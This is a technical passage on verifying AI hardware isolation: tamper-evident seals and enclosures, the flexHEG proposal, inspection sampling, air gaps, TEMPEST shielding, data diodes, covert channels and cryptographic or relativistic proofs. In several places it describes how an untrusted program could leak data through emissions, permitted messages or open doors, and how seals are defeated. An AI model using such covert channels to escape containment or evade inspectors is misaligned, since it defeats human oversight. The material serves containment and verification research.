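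| 1 | Production-grade components | None of the four |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, and covers and doors that trigger the erasure of keys when someone opens them | Also resistant, and detecting and responding at the openings |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole case, and protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | Detecting and responding everywhere |

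At level 2, someone has to inspect the device in person. At levels 3 and 4, tampering should erase the device's keys, so a remote verifier may notice that the device can no longer sign messages. AMD notes that level 3 now requires numbered or otherwise identifiable seals.

According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, have been on a historical list since 21 September 2026. Most published research on protective cases still refers to FIPS 140-2.

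### How well seals work

Nuclear inspectors use seals to find out whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested such seals. By 2006, the team had studied 244 designs closely, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards.

The team defeated every seal, meaning it could remove the seal and then replace it, or substitute a counterfeit, without detection. The median time was 43 seconds, and no seal required a sophisticated attack. More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat, with each extra dollar of price adding 0.3 seconds on average. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had also found that neither price nor advanced technology made a seal much harder to defeat.

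These tests measured what a skilled team could do with practice, not how often people defeat seals in the field. They are at least 20 years old, and some newer seals may be better. But they show that the value of an intact seal depends heavily on the opponent. A seal that looks intact after only 5% of break-ins is good evidence. Against an opponent who has practised on that design, the figure might be 95%, which would reduce the seal's strength as evidence to about 1.

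A seal's effectiveness also depends on the inspector's skill. Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with, and the experts did no better than random guessing. Many seal inspectors never receive a genuine seal for comparison. Inspectors with electronic readers tend to believe the reader even when the seal is visibly damaged.

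Johnston still thinks that seals are worth using and that a modest seal used with great care can work better than a sophisticated one used poorly. About 60% of the team's attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. The simple countermeasures more often changed how people install and check a seal than the seal itself.

Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret at the start and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve the record of a break-in until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has to reproduce the erased secret instead. The chance of guessing it is 1 in 65,536 for a two-byte secret and 1 in 4.3 billion for a four-byte secret.

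The seal also has to detect break-ins. If its sensor misses 1 in 100, the correct secret will remain after about 1% of break-ins, however long it is. A correct secret then has a strength of at most about 100 as evidence that the seal was not opened.

### Battery-backed enclosures

Some computer modules that store valuable keys use the same principle electronically. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe an IBM module inside a flexible envelope. Fine conductive tracks zigzag across the envelope in four layers, with no visible gaps and no more than 0.3 millimetres between tracks on the most sensitive layer. The protection works as follows:

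1. The factory wraps the module, fills the envelope's surroundings with hard resin and switches on a monitoring circuit.
2. The circuit continuously measures the electrical resistance of the tracks.
3. The module keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power.
4. If someone damages a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

From the factory onward, the circuit needs a battery whenever the main power is off. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure the case stayed closed. Heat and vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so suppliers typically ship the modules in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for this module.

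A higher FIPS level does not always mean that the case is harder to break into. Immler and colleagues compared an HP module's level 3 and level 4 certifications under the older standard. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

Makers usually keep the details of these enclosures secret. The secrecy may slow an attacker, but customers must then trust the maker and its certificate. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

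### A cover that yields a key

In 2019, Immler and colleagues presented a cover that needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, a method of deriving a key from small accidental differences between manufactured objects. The device measures the cover and recalculates the key when it starts, so the key does not have to stay in memory while the device is off.

The cover is a flexible circuit board with two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross in 256 places. Each crossing has a slightly different capacitance, or ability to store electric charge, because manufacturing is never perfectly even. The device measures the differences between neighbouring crossings, which gives 128 numbers and cancels much of the variation that neighbours share.

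No two measurements of the same cover are exactly alike, so the device divides the possible values into intervals. If an interval extends 3.29 standard deviations of the noise on either side of the original value, noise will push a later measurement out of it only about once in 1,000 times. In one analysis this gave intervals of 3.4 femtofarads, a very small unit of capacitance. The differences between crossings had a much larger standard deviation, 29.58 femtofarads. For values that follow a bell curve, the information in each number is about

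log2((29.58 / 3.4) × √(2πe)) = 5.2 bits,

where *e* is about 2.718. The 128 numbers therefore contain about 665 bits under ideal conditions, far more than a 128-bit key needs. With wider intervals that allow for changes in temperature, and a more cautious measure based on an attacker's best guess, each number provides 3.46 bits.

The cover protects a device in four stages:

1. At the factory, the device derives the key, encrypts its sensitive data with it and discards the key.
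2. While the device is off, it stores only the encrypted data and some information for correcting measurement errors.
3. When it starts, it checks the electrodes for breaks, measures the cover, rebuilds the key and decrypts the data.
4. While it runs, it keeps measuring the cover and erases the decrypted data if something changes.

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and damaged several to see what damage the device would detect. They calculate that a single unrepaired hole 0.3 millimetres wide changes at least 23 of the 128 numbers, which destroys about 80 bits (23 × 3.46). An attacker trying a trillion possibilities a second would need up to 38,000 years to find the right one among 2^80. Unrepaired damage was detectable with very high probability.

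The results were less conclusive when the designers tried to repair the damage. In some of these tests, the cover lost so little information that an attacker might have recovered the key by computation, although another measurement would still have revealed the intrusion. They present the design as one layer of protection and do not claim that it resists every attack. Unlike the makers of battery-backed modules, they published its structure and weaknesses, so an inspector can judge the design without relying on a certificate.

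A cover of this kind can also give a remote inspector evidence of tampering. If the key that signs a machine's reports depends on the cover, damage to the cover should stop the machine from signing. The inspector can send a fresh random number and check whether the machine returns a valid signature. A missing signature may only mean that the machine has failed, so someone still has to examine it in person.

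### The flexHEG proposal

Petrie and Aarne want to put AI chips in protective cases as part of a system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The system would let AI developers prove that they are following a rule, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model, without revealing the model. It has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip and signs a certificate if the chip's work complies with the rule. The secure enclosure prevents or reveals physical interference with the processor and the AI chip.

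The guarantee processor should have an open design, so that people who distrust its maker can examine it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different makers and act on what at least two of them report.

The version most relevant to isolation puts the guarantee processor on the data path into and out of the AI chip. This "interlock" can encrypt outgoing data so that only approved machines can read it, and it does not rely on the AI chip to report its own traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting 900 gigabytes a second would take the equivalent of about 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power. The interlock would still pass on information a program had hidden in permitted messages.

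AI chips are difficult to enclose because each produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out without giving an intruder a way in. The enclosure could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are easier to design but need opening more often. For example, if each chip has a 5% chance of needing repair each year, a sealed rack of 72 chips has a 97.5% chance of needing at least one repair that year (1 − 0.95^72). Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

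Some argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A developer who wants others to believe its claims about past work has to avoid being caught tampering. A developer who has decided to break the rule openly may no longer care about being caught, so guarantees about future use require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the developer can misuse it. False alarms then become expensive because they destroy working chips. With 100,000 chips and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, an operator would lose about 100 working chips annually.

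The argument is reasonable for limiting large training runs, because a developer would need to alter many chips to gain much. It is weaker for containment. One opened machine with a hidden transmitter could release a secret, so an inspector would have to detect every case of tampering.

### Prototypes and funding

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that monitors a chip's work by measuring its power use at high resolution. They proposed a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with a tamper-evident enclosure ready for use in one to three years. They wanted the whole flexHEG system ready for large-scale use by 2027. As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete one on a data-centre AI chip.

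Much of the known funding came earlier. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for this work, funded by Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, reproduces an announcement that gives the expected total as $4.1 million.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report, now runs a related programme, *Scaling Trust*, with nearly £50 million for research on how AI agents can work together securely. The *Scaling Trust FAQs* confirm that research on tamper-resistant hardware is eligible. Judging by their titles, none of the 14 early projects appears to be about an enclosure for AI chips.

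Chip makers are developing some of the necessary parts for other customers. In November 2026, AMD introduced Versal chips with a second piece of silicon, filled with sensors, bonded over the back of the main one. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with the protective piece. AMD is selling these reprogrammable chips to customers in defence, finance and data-centre networking. A guarantee processor could perhaps use similar protection, although these chips are not the large processors that train AI models.

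Buyers may start asking for tamper protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires contracts for AI chips to specify it. The standard notes that designers must include the security features before a chip's design goes to the factory, so buyers have to ask for them before then.

### How many devices to inspect

An inspector with 100,000 sealed devices to look after will usually examine a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the devices has been altered, the test catches an alteration with probability *d*, and the inspector checks *n* devices. The chance of finding at least one alteration is

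1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the devices are altered and the test is perfect, checking 300 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one altered device. If the test detects only half of the alterations, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%.

| Share altered | Alterations the test catches | Chance of a find in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
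|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | All | 3% | About 30,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given share of altered devices hardly depends on the size of the stock, as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. Checking only 300 devices would probably reveal that an operator had altered 1,000 out of 100,000. It would probably miss 10 altered devices, which are more than enough to break containment.

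The strength of a clean sample as evidence against tampering is how many times more likely that result is if nothing was altered than if some items were. If nothing was altered and the test gives no false alarms, a clean sample is certain. If 1% of items were altered and the test is perfect, a clean sample occurs about 4.9% of the time, so its strength against that amount of tampering is 1/0.049, or about 20. If the test catches only half of the altered items it checks, the strength is about 4.5.

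The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict which devices the inspector will choose, and that the test's failures are independent. Johnston's results make the second assumption doubtful, because someone who has learned to defeat one seal can usually defeat others of the same design. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator knows a method that always fools the test, and the test is otherwise perfect. The chance of finding a tampered device in 300 checks is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and more checks cannot raise it above 50%. Using two unrelated kinds of seal would help more than checking more devices.

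False alarms also limit what the inspector can conclude. If the test wrongly flags 1% of untouched devices, a sample of 300 from an honest operator will produce three alarms on average, and at least one 95% of the time. A single alarm is then almost no evidence of cheating. The inspector needs a slower, more reliable way to examine the flagged devices, perhaps including taking some apart.

### From an intact seal to isolation

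An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the box between the sealing and the inspection. The inspector has to trust the seal's design and trust that nobody kept duplicates or altered the seal before using it. The inspector also needs to know who had custody of the machine before the sealing, because the seal can be intact even if someone altered the machine earlier.

A verifier can use a tamper-evident enclosure to help detect theft of a chip's signing key, which remote attestation cannot reveal. Physically extracting the key should damage a good enclosure, so finding it intact makes the signed report more believable. An intact enclosure provides no evidence about attacks that don't require opening it.

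The seal does not show whether the chip was already flawed when it was sealed. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture, including hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a design), can remain undetected until the chip is in use. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early version of the flexHEG proposal, explicitly leaves the security of the assembly chain to other work. An inspector can have randomly chosen chips scanned and compared with a trusted design, but this may miss rare alterations. If one chip in 10,000 contains an extra circuit, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one.

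An intact seal also provides no evidence about whether data left the box while it was closed. A program can send data through a permitted cable, or possibly signal through heat and radio waves that pass through the case, without disturbing the seal.

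## Air gaps, shielding and one-way links

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. It removes the fastest route for data to leave the machine, but several slower ones remain.

| Remaining path | Why it stays open | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines | The machine needs electricity | Filters that pass the supply and block faster signals |
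| Radio waves | Changing currents produce them | Metal shielding, distance |
| Sound and vibration | Fans and other parts move | Sound insulation, distance |
| Heat | Almost all the electricity becomes heat, which has to leave the room | Extra heaters that keep the total constant |
| Light | Screens and indicator lamps shine | Opaque walls and covers |
| Storage media | People go in and out | Searches at the exit |

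Researchers have shown that disconnected machines can still send signals to the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) mentions radio, power lines and heat as possible routes.

People can carry far more data than any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers inspectors who run their own computers to analyse an AI developer's confidential data. Guards whom the developer trusts would control an outer room around the computers, block wires and radio waves, search people for storage devices as they left, and check what the operators' screens showed. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the developer already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

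### The Bell cipher machine

During the Second World War, the US military learned by accident how much information a machine can leak. The main public account is *TEMPEST*, a history from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Schneier (2009) identifies this history in *The Discovery of TEMPEST* as a 1972 article by Jeffrey Friedman.

The army and navy encrypted teletype messages with one-time tapes, which combine each character with a random one used only once. If the tape is random and stays secret, no amount of computing power can recover a message from its encrypted text. Bell Telephone supplied the 131-B2, the machine that combined the characters. In 1943, a Bell researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced a step, and found that the spikes revealed the original message.

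The Signal Corps, the army's communications branch, doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from one of the Corps's cipher centres, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been encrypting.

The mathematical argument for one-time tapes was still correct, but it covers only what an eavesdropper can learn from the encrypted text. The machine also had to handle the original text, and its emissions depended on that text.

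Bell proposed three remedies: shielding, filters on the lines, and masking, which hides the signal among others. Engineers built a version with shielding and filters, but it had trouble shedding heat and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each centre. That zone extends only about 50 feet from its middle, less than the distance at which Bell's engineers had just read the messages.

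After the war, the problem was largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it by reading text from the same model about a quarter of a mile down a signal line. The first of many policies on radiation then required intelligence sites to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teletype machines at once to mask the signals, or obtain a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, chosen because officials thought it was the largest zone most sites could manage.

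Engineers then tested every other cipher machine, and all of them radiated. By 1955 they had tried hydraulic parts in place of electrical ones, different batteries, and wiring meant to make every signal look alike, without much success. The agency gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which now also refers to the emission standards.

The wartime leak was a side channel. An untrusted program that can influence a machine's emissions could use them as a covert channel, so the same countermeasures matter for containment.

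### Shielding in decibels

A shielded room, or Faraday cage, has metal on all six sides. Radio waves that reach the metal drive currents in it, and these largely cancel the waves on the other side. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB):

reduction in dB = 10 × log10(power without the shield / power with it).

Every 10 dB of shielding reduces the power tenfold, so 100 dB reduces it by a factor of 10^10. If a device inside emits a milliwatt (10^−3 watts), 10^−13 watts get out.

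NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a guide from the US Navy's construction command, gives default figures for such rooms. They show how much the protection varies:

| What the room has to block | Default reduction | Power falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves, 50 MHz to 10 GHz | 100 dB | 10 billion |
| Magnetic fields at 14 kHz | 60 dB | 1 million |
| Sound | 30 dB | About 1,000 |

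The guide describes its sound rating as only minimum protection, so a room that blocks almost all radio signals may still let a loud noise through.

Every opening in a shielded room needs its own protection. Filters remove unwanted signals from the power lines, and air passes through a honeycomb of metal tubes too narrow for radio waves to get through. A door needs metal fingers around its edge to make electrical contact with the frame. The guide covers rooms of under 50 square metres, so an AI data centre would need a separate design that removes far more heat.

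### How to test a room

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) sets out a public test:

1. The tester places a transmitter inside the room and a receiver outside, if possible, and turns the antennas until the received signal is as strong as it can be.
2. The tester measures the reduction at nine frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. At the lower ones, the antennas face each other across the wall, 61 centimetres apart plus the wall's thickness.
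3. The tester repeats this around the whole door frame and at air ducts, filters and joints, and at least once for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling.
4. The lowest reduction found anywhere becomes the room's rating.

A room 20 feet square and 10 feet high has 1,600 square feet of surface, so it needs at least nine test points in addition to those at the door and other openings. Using the lowest reading is sensible because a program could send a signal out through a single weak spot.

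Visual inspection cannot confirm that a room is properly shielded. NAVFAC warns that welds that look highly satisfactory can fail the electromagnetic test, and it requires builders to check every seam with a leak detector. A building's security classification does not confirm shielding either. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that an ordinary US facility for highly classified work often relies on distance from the site's perimeter instead of radio shielding.

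A second method, from the engineering association IEEE (2007), covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz. IEEE made it inactive in March 2023 and has no project to replace it, though NAVFAC's guide still requires it. GlobalSpec's *Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures* notes that under this standard the room's owner chooses the test frequencies and the pass mark. That suits an owner who wants to protect secrets, but when an inspector suspects the owner, the inspector should choose them.

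### How much a faint signal can carry

A tenth of a picowatt sounds like nothing, but a good receiver can use much less. What matters is how the signal compares with the background noise. Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which information can get through reliably:

C = B log2(1 + S/N).

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies in use), S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power. The formula assumes Gaussian noise spread evenly over the band.

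Shielding of 100 dB does not by itself make a milliwatt transmitter undetectable to someone at the wall. It reduces the signal to a tenth of a picowatt, while unavoidable thermal noise at room temperature has a power of about 4 × 10^−15 watts in a band 1 MHz wide. A receiver that somehow collected the whole signal would get 25 times as much power from it as from the noise, and the theoretical limit on the data rate would be about 4.7 million bits per second.

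Most of the escaping power would miss a receiver farther away. Suppose one part in 25,000 reaches it, so that the signal has a thousandth of the noise's power. Then

C = 1,000,000 × log2(1.001) ≈ 1,440 bits per second.

A signal this far below the noise could still carry a 128-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. It would take about 176 years to carry a terabyte, which a person can take out on a memory card. Both times assume an ideal code, and actual systems take longer.

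When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the limit is almost proportional to S/N, so each further 10 dB of shielding lowers it about tenfold. Another 30 dB would lower the limit to 1.4 bits per second, or about 16 kilobytes a day, but no finite amount of shielding would bring it to zero.

A faint signal is also hard for an inspector to notice. If the inspector doesn't know what pattern to look for and only measures total power, a signal with S/N = 0.001 raises the reading by 0.1%. Thermal noise is proportional to absolute temperature, so warming its source by about 0.3 °C has the same effect. The intended receiver can detect the signal more easily because it can be given the pattern in advance.

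### One-way links

A machine behind an air gap may still need new data, and people usually want its output. A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in a single direction. In the optical version, a glass fibre connects a sender that has a light source but no detector to a receiver that has a detector but no light source. An ordinary fibre connection has both at each end.

In a one-way fibre link, the receiving side has no light source, and software cannot add one. By contrast, a bug or an intruder may change the behaviour of a firewall set to allow traffic in only one direction. An inspector therefore only has to confirm that nothing on the receiving side can send light back into the fibre, which doesn't require understanding any code. Because glass does not conduct electricity, the fibre can also pass through a shielded wall without a filter.

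Jones and Bowersox, in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, apply a stricter standard of checkability, since they wanted a link for publishing election results that election observers, officials and losing candidates could understand. They rejected optical fibre because it is hard to tell which way the data goes without taking the device apart. They also rejected USB and Ethernet, which need messages in both directions even to carry data one way, and chose an old and very simple type of serial port. The objection to fibre is less serious for an inspector who has the training and permission to open the device, so whether a link can be checked by inspection depends partly on who inspects it.

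The two directions protect against different things:

| Direction | What cannot use the link | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Into the machine only | Data leaving the machine | Containment, and secrecy of what the machine holds |
| Out of the machine only | Commands or data from outside | Protection against tampering |

Containment and secrecy both require information to stay inside, so both need a link that only lets data in. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, requires a diode for one-way gateways between networks of different classifications, to protect the more highly classified one. Jones and Bowersox needed a link that only let data out, because the election results were public but nobody outside should be able to alter the database.

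The receiver on a one-way link can't confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add error correction. If one message in 1,000 gets lost and losses are independent, sending each message three times reduces the loss rate to one in a billion. Allowing confirmations would make the link two-way, because a program on the receiving side could send information back by choosing which messages to confirm.

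An inward link also can't carry the program's answers back to the owner. Adding an outward link creates a two-way connection, but GCSB argues that keeping the paths separate makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to get information out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) require separate paths, each with its own checks, where a secret or top secret network meets another network. The program can still send anything that the outward checks allow. GCSB recommends monitoring the volume of data crossing a diode, which may reveal a sudden increase but not a message hidden in the usual volume.

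### Measurements and the list of channels

A passed test is evidence only about the paths, places and frequencies that the tester measured. Suppose a bad weld weakens a room's shielding at 400 MHz, and the test would miss this 5% of the time. If a sound room always passes, it is 20 times (1/0.05) as likely to pass as the faulty room, so a pass has a strength of 20 as evidence against that fault. If the weakness appears only at 30 GHz, a room is equally likely to pass the standard NSA test with or without it, so a pass has a strength of 1, which means it is no evidence against the fault.

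The result also applies only to the time of the test. NAVFAC requires testers to keep the doors closed, but people have to open them later. Suppose a room has 100 dB of shielding with its door closed and 10 dB with it open, and someone opens it for one minute a day. About 700,000 times as much energy from a steady transmitter inside would then escape in that minute as in the rest of the day. An entrance with two doors that never open together would prevent this.

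The Australian Signals Directorate requires operators to test gateways after any configuration change and at least every six months, so a fault that develops the day after a test could also remain for months. For the gateways of secret and top secret networks, it also requires operators to examine a sample of data-transfer records at least every three months, which may reveal some faults sooner.

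Continuous monitoring can extend the evidence to a whole run. An inspector could leave receivers in sealed housings around the room and record power use and the traffic on every permitted link. The owner may object that this monitoring could also pick up an honest program's secrets. The receivers would still miss signals outside their range or too faint to detect.

Cankaya and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for a whole AI data centre. Their gateway device would remove hidden information from the technical parts of each message and release messages on a fixed schedule. It would also send an inspector hashes of the contents, so the inspector could later demand the originals and check them. Optical splitters would give both sides copies of the signals to check, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The team has not yet built the hardware, and it expects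 the AI model's answers to remain by far the largest place to hide data.

The design assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the data centre and relies on physical monitoring to ensure this. Its designers aim to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared computations, since they think that preventing even single bits from escaping is probably futile.

An inspector has to trust that the list of channels is complete, as with a log of the boundary, because no instrument can confirm it. Bell's engineers identified three kinds of leak in the 131-B2. Government researchers later added fluctuations on the power line, then sound. Crypto Museum, a website about historical cipher machines, now lists seven recognised kinds, including vibration and light. An inspector who checked a machine against Bell's list in 1944 could have found no leaks of those three kinds and still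 missed the other four.

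## Evidence from the speed of light, limited memory and quantum correlations

An inspector's list of channels may be incomplete, but no channel can carry a message faster than light, whether it uses radio, cables, sound or something nobody has thought of. If two machines are *d* metres apart, a message takes at least *d*/*c* seconds to get from one to the other, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. Over 60 metres, this is 0.2 microseconds.

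### Relativistic proofs

Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, used this limit to stop two machines from coordinating their answers, a method they compare to police questioning suspects in separate rooms. The machines, called provers, claim that they can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard for large networks. The test is also general, because any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be translated into a colouring problem.

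The proof consists of many rounds:

1. The provers agree in advance on a colouring, with the three colours shuffled afresh for each round. They split each point's colour (0, 1 or 2) into two labels that add up to it modulo 3. A point of colour 2 might have the labels 0 and 2, or 1 and 1.
2. Two verifiers, one beside each prover, each send a question at the same moment. The question names a link in the network and asks for either the first or the second labels.
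3. Each prover replies with the requested label for both ends of the link.
4. If the verifiers asked about the same link but different labels, they add the answers to get the colours of its two ends, which must differ.
5. If they asked for the same label of a point that their links share, the two answers must match.

One label alone is a random number. In each round, the verifiers see at most two different colours, which the provers have shuffled, so the verifiers learn only that a colouring exists. Provers who don't know a colouring will eventually give inconsistent answers, unless each can find out what the other was asked. The verifiers therefore accept an answer only if it arrives before information about the other question could have crossed the gap.

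| | Longer distance | Shorter distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 390 m | 60 m |
| Time light needs to cross it | 1.3 microseconds | 0.2 microseconds |
| Time from question to answer | 0.84 microseconds | At most 0.192 microseconds |
| Rounds per second | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Time for the whole proof | About 2 seconds | About 1 second |

The network had 588 points and 1,097 links. Cheating provers pass 5 × 1,097 × *k* rounds with probability at most e^−*k*. Alikhani and colleagues chose *k* = 100, which takes 548,500 rounds and limits the probability to about 4 in 10^44.

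This figure assumes that the provers share only ordinary information. Provers that share entangled particles, whose measured properties can match more closely than ordinary physics allows, might do better. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019) presents one protocol for two ordinary provers and another for three entangled ones. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) reports a later experiment that used a different protocol, with a proof that covers quantum provers.

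The verifiers must trust their own clocks, positions and random choices, but not the provers' hardware. They don't need to know where the provers are, because the calculation uses only the distance between the verifiers. A late answer would show that the guarantee had failed for that round.

The method suits short exchanges. In the 60-metre experiment, a new round began every 2 microseconds, and the timing ruled out communication for less than a tenth of each round, so the provers could have communicated for most of the run. To keep two machines from exchanging anything during an hour-long computation, an operator would have to put them more than a billion kilometres apart, about seven times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Even then, a message sent at the start would arrive at the end. Distance also doesn't protect against a listener next to one of the machines. It can rule out coordination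 between parties during one quick exchange, but they can still share information afterwards.

### Filling a device's memory

A device with room for exactly *n* bits cannot store *n* random bits and anything else. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), use this fact to clear a device that may contain malicious software:

1. The verifier sends *n* random bits, which the device writes over its whole memory.
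2. The device reads all the bits back to the verifier.
3. If they match, the verifier sends the new program.
4. The device confirms that it has received the program correctly.

If malicious software keeps *m* bits of memory for itself, the device has to guess *m* bits of the random data, and succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2^*m*. A 16-byte program would go undetected with probability at most 1 in 2^128. The guarantee needs no hardness assumption, but the verifier must know the size of the memory and trust that nobody has changed the hardware. The device also needs a small piece of read-only code to receive and return the bits.

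Sending the whole memory in both directions is slow. A server with 2 terabytes of memory and storage would need about 27 minutes each way over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short checksum, but that version is not unconditionally secure.

Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, aim to show that a machine's entire state consists of content that a verifier chose. They point out that malicious software can survive restarts by hiding in components such as disk controllers and network cards. The verifier tells the machine to load the chosen content, then sends random numbers that define a long polynomial calculation over everything in the machine's memory and registers. The machine must finish this calculation within a set time.

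The calculation uses Horner's rule, which rewrites 3x² + 5x + 1 as (3x + 5)x + 1 to avoid computing powers separately. Gligor and Woo prove that, in a detailed model of a processor, no program can do their calculation with less memory or in less time, except with a tiny probability. A machine that keeps extra code should therefore give a wrong or late answer. With *k* random numbers and a polynomial of degree *d*, the minimums are *k* + 22 words of working memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* steps. For *k* = 64, this gives 86 words and 2,280*d* steps, and their preliminary measurements suggest that ordinary hardware can handle this.

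Unlike remote attestation, this method does not rely on a secret key inside a chip, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip's maker to protect one. The verifier still needs a correct specification of the machine. A recent paper on the idea, *TrustCheckpoints* (2025), is about embedded devices.

### The missing helper

Both methods fail if the device can get outside help. Malicious software could forward the random bits to another computer and fetch them when the verifier asks. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier during the check. Gligor and Woo test all of a machine's components together so that one can't help another. Their time limits apply to the machine's own processors, so a verifier would have to rule out help from a faster computer elsewhere by other means.

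These checks therefore assume isolation and do not establish it. A device with a good helper passes as reliably as an honest one, so a pass doesn't help show whether the device had a helper (the likelihood ratio is 1).

Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues report in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that most software-based erasure proofs assume the device cannot get outside help, which an operator might have to enforce with jamming or a Faraday cage. They weaken this assumption by limiting the time for each reply. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and times each reply. With a limit of 1 microsecond, a helper more than 150 metres away cannot contribute, because even a signal at the speed of light could not travel there and back in time. A second version saves bandwidth by having the device compute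 the data from a short seed.

Random questions can miss a small program. A device that has kept 5% of its memory for something else has about a 0.6% chance of answering 100 questions correctly (0.95^100). If it has kept only 0.1%, the chance is about 90%, so the verifier would need to ask thousands of questions. Random questions also don't rule out a helper in the next room.

After a successful check, the verifier can load software such as a formally verified kernel and know that it starts from a clean state. The check provides no evidence about what the machine does later.

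### The CHSH test

Quantum physics allows a user to test whether a device's outputs are private without knowing how the device works. The usual test is CHSH, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Two devices in separate rooms each receive a random question, 0 or 1, and each answers +1 or −1. For each pair of questions, let E be the average of the two answers multiplied together. The users then calculate

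S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

Suppose that each device has a prepared answer to each question, a₀ and a₁ for one device and b₀ and b₁ for the other. Then each set of prepared answers contributes

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they differ, the first is zero. Either way the total is 2 or −2, so the average cannot exceed 2. Sharing a list of random answers doesn't help, because the same limit applies to every entry. Devices that measure entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

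An outsider who knew every answer in advance would in effect have a list of prepared answers, and such a list cannot give more than 2. A higher value of S therefore limits what any outsider can know. If quantum theory is correct, the chance of guessing one device's answer is at most

(1 + √(2 − S²/4)) / 2.

| S | Outsider's best chance of guessing an answer | Unguessable bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
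| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
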